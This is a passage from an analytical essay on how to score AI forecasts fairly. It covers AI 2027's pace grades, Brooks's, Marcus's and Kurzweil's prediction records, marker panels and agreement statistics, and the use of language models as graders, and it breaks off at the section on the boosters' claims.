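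For the scenario's mechanism, the most important grades are those on AI's effect on AI research. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up the work of building better AI, and it predicted that this work would go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The group judged progress here to be behind pace, mainly because it now thought AI had helped less at the start of 2025 than it had assumed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed, but coding is only part of research, and experiments still have to wait for computing power. An overall average pace of 65% could look respectable while this one input lagged.

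Some of the verdicts in words were close calls. The scenario predicted that the most extreme incidents of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, wouldn't recur in real use. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users didn't encourage. Users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour, and the AI Futures Project left it unclear how far the incident counted. The group also admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was "an easy one" because it was already true at publication.

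#### What the slower pace did to the forecasts

In the scenario, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the same events to between late 2027 and mid-2029, as the group reported. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

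The forecasters themselves expected even later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2029 for fully automated coding and expected superintelligence about a year after that. Eli Lifland's median for automated coding was in the early 2030s, and he expected superintelligence about two years later.

These dates had moved again by November 2026. Lifland and his colleagues all then expected that, barring a deliberate slowdown, 2027 would bring AI that a company would value more than its entire human research staff. That milestone is different from superintelligence, but the new forecasts are much closer to the original scenario. A timing score based on the pace so far is only provisional, because a process that starts slowly can still catch up.

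Measured time horizons were not obviously catching up with the scenario. Its central trajectory put the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The rough extrapolation used for the reliability example, applied to METR's November results, gives about two to five hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, reaching 120 hours will take another 16 to 21 months. The total would then be about 36 to 41 months instead of 20, or about half the scenario's pace. This calculation combines older and newer sets of tasks, and the AI Futures Project had warned that horizons would become harder to measure as AI improved. It is still a reason not to treat the group's earlier dates as proof that the scenario is back on schedule.

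### Rodney Brooks's dated scepticism

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published sceptical, dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and some add a year by which it should have happened. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He finds this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

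| Brooks's 2018 prediction | His dates | His comments by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Half achieved, so the date was too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Nothing demonstrated |
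| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, on sale no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration that copes with even a single step |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | A few single-purpose demonstrations |

Brooks marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, but he sometimes treats a "no earlier than" date as a limit and sometimes as the date he expected. No parcel robot appeared in 2025, which is consistent with a limit of 2025, yet he laments the lack of progress as a disappointed hope. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, but delay can't make a claim that something won't happen before 2030 false. A marker should score "no earlier than"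 dates as limits, and score an expected date only where Brooks gave one, as he did with the conversational agent.

In the same update he settled seven of his predictions early, including those about parcel delivery and care for the elderly, reasoning that eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He is probably right, but a marker loses nothing by calling these marks provisional until 2028.

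Brooks's best-known success is also his most doubtful. He had predicted that the next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work that somebody had already published. ChatGPT made language models famous around the start of 2023, and the paper behind their design dates from 2017. If language models count, the timing error is zero. But he had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are deep learning. He himself describes them as built on the same kind of network "with many more layers". If they don't count, the prediction is still open until the end of 2027. Brooks did foresee how fast a new idea could take over the field, but he freely says that he had no idea it would be language models, and that at the start of 2023 he had thought it might be neurosymbolic AI.

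Another of his labels, "hemming and hawing", covers technology that seems to have arrived but in his view isn't what its makers promised. Waymo's taxis have no driver on board, but remote staff sometimes tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help that some were left blocking junctions. Brooks argues that he should still get credit for doubting truly driverless taxis, since companies in 2018 were promising cars that drove themselves. His reading of the old claim is fair, but it shouldn't be the only one, because most passengers would call the cars driverless.

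He also predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts Waymo-style services with remote help towards the 50, which makes his prediction easier to refute, though he still expects it to hold. Changing a definition after the fact is much less suspicious when it makes the prediction more likely to fail.

### Four tests for the stated reason

A correct result doesn't show that the predictor understood why it would happen. Luu makes the point about Zitron's record: somebody could be right every time "and also be wrong because all of their reasons are wrong". Such a person may be lucky, or may have good intuitions that they can't put into words. The opposite also happens, when sound reasoning leads to a forecast that simply doesn't come true. (Luu thought Zitron was wrong on both counts, which spared him the harder judgement.)

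Four tests help to separate these cases.

1. **The predictor stated the reason beforehand.** Brooks wrote in 2018 that what is easy for humans is "still very, very hard for robots". That can support his forecast about home robots in a way that an explanation first offered in 2026 couldn't.
2. **A rival theory expected something else.** If both sides expected the same thing, the result can't favour either side's explanation.
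3. **The observed cause matches the stated one.** Suppose a critic predicts that progress will stall because companies run out of text to train on, and it stalls because governments restrict computing power. The forecast is right and the mechanism is wrong.
4. **Nobody has redefined the key words since.** A theory can always survive if its supporters stretch its terms to cover whatever happened.

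The marker gives each test 0, ½ or 1 and uses the lowest score as the mechanism mark. An average would be too generous, because a reason unrelated to the outcome could get three-quarters of the credit just by being old, controversial and clearly worded.

The second test is easiest if the rivals have agreed in advance what each theory predicts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that opposing schools negotiate bets on the issues that divide them, stating how far each result should change their minds. They also propose keeping "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage people to honour those bets. The name refers to Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who distinguished theories that predict new facts from theories whose defenders patch them after each surprise. Critics and boosters of AI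 made few such agreements in 2022, so a marker has to use each side's writing to reconstruct what it expected.

### Did scaling run out, and did AI need symbols?

Marcus based his forecasts that AI would stay unreliable and fall short of AGI on two claims about mechanism. He claimed that making networks bigger would stop working and that reliable reasoning would need a neurosymbolic hybrid. He gave no date for either claim, so neither gets a score for timing.

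Both claims clearly pass the first test, and the hybrid claim goes back to his 2001 book. The disagreement is about what happened next, when companies added two things to their language models. One was heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a computer rewards a model for results, such as code that passes its tests, instead of training it only to imitate text. The other was tools, which models learned to use to search the web, run programs and edit files. Anthropic's Claude Code combines the two by putting a language model inside an ordinary program that lets it read a project, change the code, run it and try again. According to the AI Futures Project, usage of Claude Code grew more than tenfold in the three months to September 2025.

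#### Whether pure scaling ran out

Marcus can argue that recent progress didn't come from making the basic network bigger. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before. It also thought that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of the same underlying model. Yet AI's ability to complete long tasks grew enormously over that period. If those estimates are right, the gains came from something other than size. In 2022 Marcus had promised to admit defeat only to a bigger GPT-3, and today's leading models are much more than bigger versions of GPT-3.

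Boosters can answer that reinforcement learning is also a form of scaling, because it gives the same kind of network more computing power, more data (in the form of attempted solutions) and more training. The group's figures support this, since total computing power kept growing mostly as *AI 2027* had predicted even while the largest single run apparently did not. Companies may also have stopped enlarging their models because reinforcement learning was a better use of the money at the time, not because size no longer helped. The AI Futures Project calls its uncertainty about training runs "extremely wide", because companies keep the details secret.

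A marker should also compare Marcus's claim with what the boosters expected in 2022. Someone who took de Freitas's slogan about scale literally has lost the argument to Marcus, but de Freitas could say that his thread had asked for more than size. Opinion has since moved toward Marcus, who could cite concerns raised by Sutskever and by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. But the comparison should be with the views of 2022, and Sutskever's and Sutton's later doubts don't show what caused the progress in between.

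#### Whether hybrids were necessary

The best case for the hybrid claim is an anecdote from Brooks. The first time he used ChatGPT, he asked which functions to call in a program for Apple computers, and it gave him detailed instructions with plausible function names. The linker, a purely symbolic program that follows exact rules to connect code to existing functions, rejected the names because no such functions existed. In a tool like Claude Code, the model would receive that error and could correct its mistake. Brooks writes that more training doesn't necessarily make things better but that "Boxing things in does," and he considers coding assistants a great example of how to make language models useful by surrounding them with other mechanisms.

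The case against is that linkers are decades old and catch human mistakes in the same way. Nobody takes a programmer's use of a linker as evidence that the brain needs symbolic parts. On this view, the difference is that the model became good enough to use the error message to find a solution. GPT-3 with the same linker would mostly have kept making errors.

Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two systems together had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both combined neural networks with symbolic methods, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later the company announced a gold-medal score from a version of Gemini that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Hybrid systems therefore reached medal standard first, as Marcus might have hoped, but they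 turned out not to be necessary for that task.

How much credit the hybrid claim deserves depends on what "hybrid" means. If it means a network that can call ordinary programs, the leading coding agents are hybrids, but few boosters had denied that a model might use a computer. In a 2020 essay, Gwern had already imagined language models working as parts of other AI systems. If it means explicit symbol manipulation inside the system's own reasoning, boosters did deny it, but the ordinary-language proofs count against the claim. Companies could have hidden such machinery in their models, so the mark for this second reading might change if they published their designs.

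| Reading of Marcus's claims | Stated beforehand | Rivals expected otherwise | Cause matches | No redefinition | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone won't be enough | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| More computing power will stop bringing large gains | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Models will need to call symbolic programs | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Models will need symbols within their own reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

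Most of the weight for the scaling claim goes to the "size alone" reading, because Marcus spelled out that meaning himself. With an illustrative weight of 0.8 on that reading, the claim gets a mechanism mark of 0.4. His 2022 writing supports both readings of "hybrid" about equally, so the hybrid claim gets 0.25. The scaling claim's ½ for rival expectations would rise to 1 if the rival believed that only size mattered. The lack of a direct test would still limit the mark, because nobody has published results from a model that is just GPT-3 made vastly bigger.

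The hybrid claim would be easier to test. A marker could give the same programming problems to an old model and a new one, each with and without tools. If the old model with tools beat the new one without them, the improvement would be mostly due to the symbolic programs, and Marcus's mark should rise. If the new model without tools did better, the improvement would be mostly due to its training.

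## Choosing the markers and checking that they agree

Whether a coding agent counts as a "hybrid" is a matter of judgement, so another marker could reasonably give Marcus a higher or lower mark for that claim. Such judgements can change a score greatly, as with Kurzweil's predictions, which different people have graded at anywhere from 7% to 86%.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to the totals that King (2011) quotes in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, he marked 115 of the 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% he gave himself combines the top two grades.

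Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted outside opinions on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so he split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers online to mark them (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, producing 531 marks. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and chose between true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, marked the same statements more harshly. In 2022, Luu marked 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list and passed four of them.

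| Marker | Material | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Correct or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 of the same statements | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's second panel, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
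| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions, most of them for 2019 | True as written | 7% |

### Where the gap comes from

Kurzweil scored his own predictions twice as high as Armstrong's volunteers did. Leniency about dates can't explain the gap, because the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. Kurzweil's scale wasn't obviously more lenient either, since both scores count a second-best grade as a success.

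Splitting the text into more predictions explains some of the difference. If the 25 extra statements on Armstrong's list were all failures that Kurzweil had folded into other predictions, his 127 successes out of 172 would still come to 74%. Leaving out the volunteers' undecided marks, about 12% of the total, raises the score they gave from 42% to 48%. The remaining 26 or so of the original 44 percentage points must come mostly from how the markers read the words and what they believed about the world. This estimate is rough because the two lists may divide the text differently in many more than 25 places.

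The two sides read the words differently. Armstrong told his volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, and to call a prediction true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. By Armstrong's account, Kurzweil had settled nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. One commenter thought that Kurzweil used "common" to describe anything on sale, regardless of its price or how many people owned it.

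Factual mistakes are harder to measure. A reader who re-marked ten of the predictions was about to fail one until a newspaper link in Armstrong's post showed that the technology existed. Volunteers who don't follow technology closely will miss other cases like this. Kurzweil could make the opposite mistake and think new products were more widespread than they were. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and counting how many marks changed. If a volunteer changed a mark on learning that a product existed, the original mark was based on a factual mistake. Any disagreement that remained after the volunteer accepted the facts would be about the prediction's wording.

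The 12-point gap between the two volunteer groups can't come from splitting, because both groups marked nearly the same list on the same scale. But the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to mark, and they weren't told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. They also gave only 33 second opinions, so most statements had a single marker, and nobody could tell whether a low mark was due to a harsh volunteer or a bad prediction.

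### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, and this time 34 people returned marks, 24 of them for all 105 statements. Of all the marks, 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 50% false. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* reports that the markers were told to ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered for the predictions about remote learning, some of which looked much more accurate a few months after their deadline.

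With so many markers, Armstrong could measure how far they agreed on each statement by numbering the grades from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and taking the standard deviation of the marks. This would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half chose 1 and half chose 5. The average was 0.97. The markers agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they marked false, including a prediction that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", because each marker had to decide how much those two phrases required.

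Luu objected that adding up everyone's marks doesn't give the share of predictions that came true. He averaged the marks for each statement instead and rounded to the nearest grade, which left only 3 of the 105 statements, or 3%, as "true". His objection to reading the 12% as a share of predictions is fair, but averaging pulls statements towards the middle of the scale. If four people in five call a statement true and the fifth calls it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also affects the other end of the scale, where 50% of the marks were plainly false but only about 30% of the statements are under Luu's method. Publishing the full spread of marks for each statement, as Armstrong did, lets readers use either method.

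The second panel's results also help explain the 7% that Luu gave Kurzweil. About three-fifths of the predictions on Luu's list were for 2019, when Kurzweil did worse. Armstrong's two panels would have given a typical list with that mix of dates about 31%. The 2019 predictions therefore account for perhaps 11 of the 35 points between 42% and 7%, and most of the rest probably comes from Luu's stricter marking. He gave no credit for weakly true predictions and failed any with one false part. He also worked from Wikipedia's summaries, which may have left out some of Kurzweil's qualifications.

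### What self-marking is good for

Kurzweil had reasons to mark himself generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes the businesses that depended on his credibility, including Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course. He in turn accused his critics of picking out his few mistakes and ignoring everything he got right. That is a reasonable complaint about hand-picked lists of failures, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong, who had volunteers mark every statement.

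Some people mark themselves harshly. The programmer Steve Yegge thought that Luu and others had been too generous to his predictions from 2004. Brooks started his yearly reviews to discipline himself, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) he describes them as part of "self certifying the seriousness" of his predictions. But readers can't tell whether someone has marked their own predictions harshly or leniently unless they mark some of those predictions too.

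Self-marking is still useful as evidence of what the predictor meant. If Kurzweil explains that by "common" he meant "on sale", the marker can add that reading to the list, with a low weight because he gave the explanation after the fact. The published results should show the predictor's own score next to the panel's but exclude it from the panel's average.

### A panel from both camps

The markers' loyalties are a more serious problem for claims about AI than they were for Kurzweil's predictions. Luu complained that Armstrong's volunteers came largely from one online community, LessWrong, and doubted its readers' collective judgment. The same complaint could be made about a panel drawn from Marcus's subscribers or an AI company's staff, even if its members were honest.

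A workable panel might have two people who sympathise with the symbolic critics, two who sympathise with the scaling boosters, and two with no public position. The organiser should choose them before anyone sees the claims and recruit extra people, since half of Armstrong's first volunteers never sent in a mark. Every member should mark every claim if there is time. Otherwise, each claim needs at least one marker from each camp.

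All the markers should get the same file for each claim, containing the original passage, the frozen readings and the evidence. This removes most disagreements about facts. Anyone who finds new evidence gives it to the organiser, who passes it to the whole panel.

The organiser should remove the predictor's name and mix the claims of critics and boosters in random order. This won't always hide who made a claim, because many markers will recognise Marcus's promise to retire or de Freitas's "The Game is Over!", and paraphrasing such lines could change what they mean. The organiser can therefore ask the markers which authors they recognised. If markers who sympathise with the critics give Marcus higher marks when they recognise him, that suggests loyalty is affecting their marking, though his famous claims may also differ from his obscure ones.

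The panel members should mark alone and send in their marks before any discussion. Afterwards they can read each other's reasons and revise, but the organiser should keep both sets of marks, because agreement after a discussion may only mean that one member was persuasive. A commenter on Armstrong's instructions for the second panel recommended asking markers now and then whether their answers ought to be inverted. If 1 means true and 5 means false, somebody may well read the scale backwards and give marks opposite to everyone else's.

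The panel doesn't need to reach a consensus. If the critics' sympathisers give a claim an average truth credit of 0.60 and the boosters' sympathisers give it 0.28, the organiser can publish 0.44 with both figures beside it, so readers know the score is a compromise. If every marker gave another claim 0.44, readers could rely on that score much more.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims on which two markers give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people who each call most claims true will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two markers, corrects for this:

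κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In the invented example below, two pairs of markers each judge 20 claims.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both markers choose true | 12 | 7 |
| Both markers choose false | 2 | 7 |
| Only the first marker chooses true | 4 | 3 |
| Only the second marker chooses true | 2 | 3 |
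| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 62% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.21 | 0.40 |

In pair A, the first marker calls 80% of the claims true and the second calls 70% true. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 62% of the time, with both choosing true for 56% of claims (0.8 × 0.7) and both choosing false for 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Their actual agreement of 70% is only 8 points higher. Pair B also agrees 70% of the time, but its verdicts are evenly divided between true and false, so chance would produce only 50% agreement.

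Twenty claims are too few to measure agreement reliably. The margin of error on pair A's kappa is about ±0.5, and reducing it to ±0.2 would take around 140 claims. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, suits truth credits better because it works for larger panels, allows for missing marks and can treat 0.4 and 0.5 as closer together than 0 and 1.

Neither number measures how generously each panel member scores, so a marker should also publish each member's average, separately for critics' claims and boosters' claims. Low agreement is a reason to recheck the wording of the criteria. If the panel still disagrees about a claim after that, the claim may be too vague to score with confidence.

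### Language models as markers

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that an expert forecaster needed an average of 13 minutes to settle one question, even with help from AI. At that speed, one person would need about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, to mark the 2,218 claims that davegoldblatt extracted from Marcus's posts. If six people each marked every claim, they would need about 72 working weeks in total.

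In an early attempt to automate the work, Spicer gave a language model one of the Asimov articles that Arb Research had marked. The model extracted 15 predictions, while Arb's staff had found 14. Ten of Arb's predictions matched one of the model's, and the model gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. Spicer thought the four it missed either had little to do with technology, such as one about birth rates, or were covered by the model's broader predictions about space.

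Seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agreement may also partly reflect changes Spicer made to the instructions. The model's scores had been harsher than Arb's, so he adjusted the instructions a few times to bring them closer. Adjusting on one article and testing on another would have shown whether the instructions matched Arb's standards beyond the article used to adjust them.

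Bosse and colleagues ran a much larger test with precisely worded questions. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with web search settled 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. When their answers differed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. A human expert then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors, which implies an error rate between 2% and 10%.

The three copies disagreed on 131 questions, about 9%. The two with identical instructions differed from each other on 70 questions. The third had differently worded instructions and differed from each of the others on 100 to 102. So a good part of the disagreement was random, and the rewording added more.

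The models were particularly bad at identifying questions that had no answer. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the system annulled only one of them. Gemini on its own wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499. It tended to rely on the snippets in search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed those sources. Failing to annul questions is a serious weakness in a marker of loosely worded predictions, because many of them can't be scored. Bosse and colleagues had also filtered out every question that looked ambiguous, so 5% is probably the lowest error rate we could expect for claims like "will never truly understand".

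Models disagree much more when nobody defines the terms. In *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, kostaj (2026) gave five models 1,000 claims and told them to answer "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False" with no explanation. On 21% of the claims, at least one model answered "True" while another answered "False".

Readers pointed out that some of the disagreement came from the test. The instructions didn't define the labels, and a statement can be both true and misleading. Three of the models apparently couldn't search the web, yet one claim was that Ukraine had attacked Moscow with drones on a certain day in May 2026. Without a search, the only honest answer was "I don't know", which wasn't an option. kostaj replied that an earlier version had allowed models to abstain, but some used that option to avoid hard questions. Another reader objected that nobody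 could tell disagreement between models from one model's variation between runs. kostaj agreed to publish repeat runs, have people label the 1,000 claims, and consider restoring the "I don't know" option and defining the labels.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show what reduces disagreement, but they fit the idea that a model can apply clear criteria fairly well and is unreliable when it has to invent them. A person should therefore write the readings and the criteria, and the instructions should define "unscoreable" as a possible verdict. Several of kostaj's readers also recommended asking the model for its reasoning before its verdict, because a model that gives its verdict first may use the explanation to defend it.

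### The Marcus Claims Dataset

The largest test of a critic's record, the Marcus Claims Dataset, relies entirely on models for its verdicts. davegoldblatt published it in March 2026 in the public GitHub repository marcus-claims-dataset. It gives a verdict on every claim as of 2 March 2026. Anthropic's Claude judged the 2,218 claims one by one, and ChatGPT separately judged 164 broader themes against AI companies' own documents. A further step reconciled the two sets of judgments.

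davegoldblatt concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong on claims that could be checked, and that his specific technical criticisms were his best work. The two models agreed on some groups of claims, such as those about security weaknesses. Of 120 claims about hallucinations, Claude marked 57% as supported. Marcus did worst when he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he made that argument more often even as the evidence against it grew.

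No human checked the verdicts, and several commenters on frontpage objected to that. One refused an invitation to look for errors, saying davegoldblatt should have done so before publishing. Another asked why Claude had marked a 2023 claim about driver-assistance systems as supported, since the file included no reason or source. davegoldblatt conceded that there was no evidence trail and that the verdict amounted for now to "Claude said so". He also conceded that having a language model judge claims about language models was circular, and had no good answer beyond inviting people to check.

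A third commenter read the supported claims and found that many were banal or matters of opinion. One was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Marcus presumably wrote this about a faulty AI-generated picture, and it isn't a prediction. Such remarks raise his score without showing foresight. When someone else argued that an overall percentage was the wrong measure, davegoldblatt agreed and called Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction".

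davegoldblatt's main defence was that the pattern across many claims is informative even if any single verdict is arguable. This works if the model's mistakes cancel out, but not if they lean one way. Suppose Claude wrongly supported 30% of the hallucination claims that didn't deserve it and made no other mistakes. The true share would then be 39% instead of 57%. If it had wrongly withheld support from 30% of the claims that did deserve it, the true share would be 81%. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because the same lean would affect every new claim.

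davegoldblatt himself came to describe the dataset as closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". It is useful for finding what Marcus wrote about a subject and when, which would take a person weeks. Its percentages shouldn't count as his score until people have checked a sample of them.

### Checks an outsider can run

Anyone can check the published verdicts by re-marking a random sample of claims. The checker should hide the verdicts first, because seeing a mark makes it easier to agree with it. Re-marking 30 claims at 13 minutes each takes about six and a half hours. If none of the 30 verdicts is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 10% (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size). If 20 out of 100 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 12% and 28%.

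It is better to draw half the sample from claims marked as supported and half from claims marked as contradicted, and to count the errors in each half separately. Ten errors in each direction may roughly cancel out in the overall score, but 20 in the same direction would shift it a lot. The checker then has to weight the two halves by how common each verdict is in the full dataset.

Rewording the instructions tests whether the verdicts depend on incidental phrasing. The checker should first run the original instructions twice, because some verdicts will change even when the wording doesn't, as they did between Bosse and colleagues' two identical copies of Gemini. Only changes beyond that number should be attributed to the wording. If the instructions don't define "supported" and "contradicted", adding definitions is the most useful change to try.

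Another good test is to reverse the claims. The model marks "Agents will be unreliable in 2025" and, in a separate conversation, "Agents will be reliable in 2025". If it supports both, its marks reflect a tendency to agree with whatever claim it is given. One of Armstrong's readers proposed this test for human markers and expected the two rates of agreement to add up to more than 100%, as happens with horoscopes. The checker can also replace Marcus's name with Altman's, or remove it, and see whether the marks change.

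Swapping in a model from another company can expose one model's peculiarities and, with little effort, identify the claims that most need a person's judgment. If two models disagree on 15% of the 2,218 claims, a person has about 330 to settle, which would take some 72 hours instead of the 480 needed for all of them. The person should also check a few dozen claims on which the models agree, because the models learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. Bosse and colleagues' expert found errors even in a system that compared several models' answers.

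## Marking symbolic critics and scaling boosters by one rule

Eight claims are enough to show the whole procedure. Four come from the list of 25 predictions that Marcus published at the start of January 2025. The other four come from people who expected scaling to succeed: Musk, Altman, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *Situational Awareness*. Each claim gets weighted readings, a truth credit (s), a stated confidence (p), a baseline probability (q) and a logarithmic score against that baseline.

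The weights and baselines are again illustrative, so the reasons matter more than the second decimal place.

### Turning both sides' words into probabilities

The same degree of confidence has to become the same number, whoever expressed it. Here Marcus's "high confidence" counts as 95%. His "medium confidence" and Musk's "probably" both count as 70%, a little under the 73% that people gave "likely" on average in Wintle and colleagues' survey. Marcus's "could", which he listed under low confidence, and Altman's "may" both count as 40%, close to the 37% that people give "possible".

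Amodei gave a range of three to six months for his prediction. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a detailed check of the claim by an AI safety group, takes the middle of that range as his median and infers a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and later wrote "We are on course for AGI by 2027", but he also warned that "the error bars are large". Assigning 65% to his forecast as well is a compromise between those phrases.

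Baselines stay between 5% and 95%. A floor without a matching ceiling would favour one side, because "AGI will arrive" and "AGI won't arrive" are opposite answers to the same question.

### The critics' claims

Marcus's prediction that "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" directly answered Musk, whose forecast he quoted at the top of his list. Marcus warned in the same entry that people would try to weaken the definition, so a system that only beats most adults at written exams doesn't refute his claim. The claim is true because even the best agents of 2025 failed many software tasks that take a skilled person a few hours. But hardly any informed people expected otherwise, so q is at its maximum and Marcus gets no credit.

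Marcus also predicted that "No single system will solve more than 4" of the Marcus–Brundage tasks in 2025. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the ten tasks as the terms of a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. The rest range from writing legal briefs with no invented cases to making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

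The bet's judges can credit a task that AI could do with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it, so a lack of demonstrations doesn't quite prove Marcus right. But five successes would have had to include at least one task at expert level or above, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of other people's forecasts, credits AI with "perhaps" the reading task. The claim gets full credit for truth.

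The nearest evidence for its baseline is Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, where 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the whole bet in January 2025. Passing five tasks within a year seemed less likely than passing eight within three, so q is 0.90, though that is a guess. The stakes don't help estimate p. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that normally make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. However, both men promised to give their money away whoever won, so the result only decides who picks the charity. Marcus and Brundage also ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

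Among his low-confidence predictions, Marcus wrote that "There could continue to be no 'GPT-5 level' model" throughout 2025. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August, but the name alone doesn't make the prediction false, because Marcus had defined the term as "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". One reading, with a weight of 0.6, is that no single release would be judged such a leap. That came true, as far as anyone can tell without a survey. Marcus called GPT-5 underwhelming, and many of its users were disappointed too.

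The other reading is that no model would be a huge leap over GPT-4, a comparison Marcus made in the same entry. This reading gets a 0 because the best scores on the computer tasks and the very hard mathematics in AI Digest's survey rose steeply during 2025. Marcus could object that he had expected models to become very good at some tasks while barely improving at others. A marker who accepts this objection would raise the truth credit from 0.6 to 1.

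Marcus predicted with medium confidence that "Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent", but gave no measure of prominence. The most natural reading is that openly neurosymbolic work would attract far more attention. Marcus was keen to see this happen, yet his year-end review described it only as "starting to rise", which falls short of "much more prominent". This is thin evidence, and a count of papers and conference talks before and after the prediction could overturn the mark. On a looser reading, the claim covers any combination of a neural network with ordinary programs. Coding agents that fit this description spread very quickly in 2025, but most informed people expected them to, so the looser reading has a high baseline.

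### The boosters' claims

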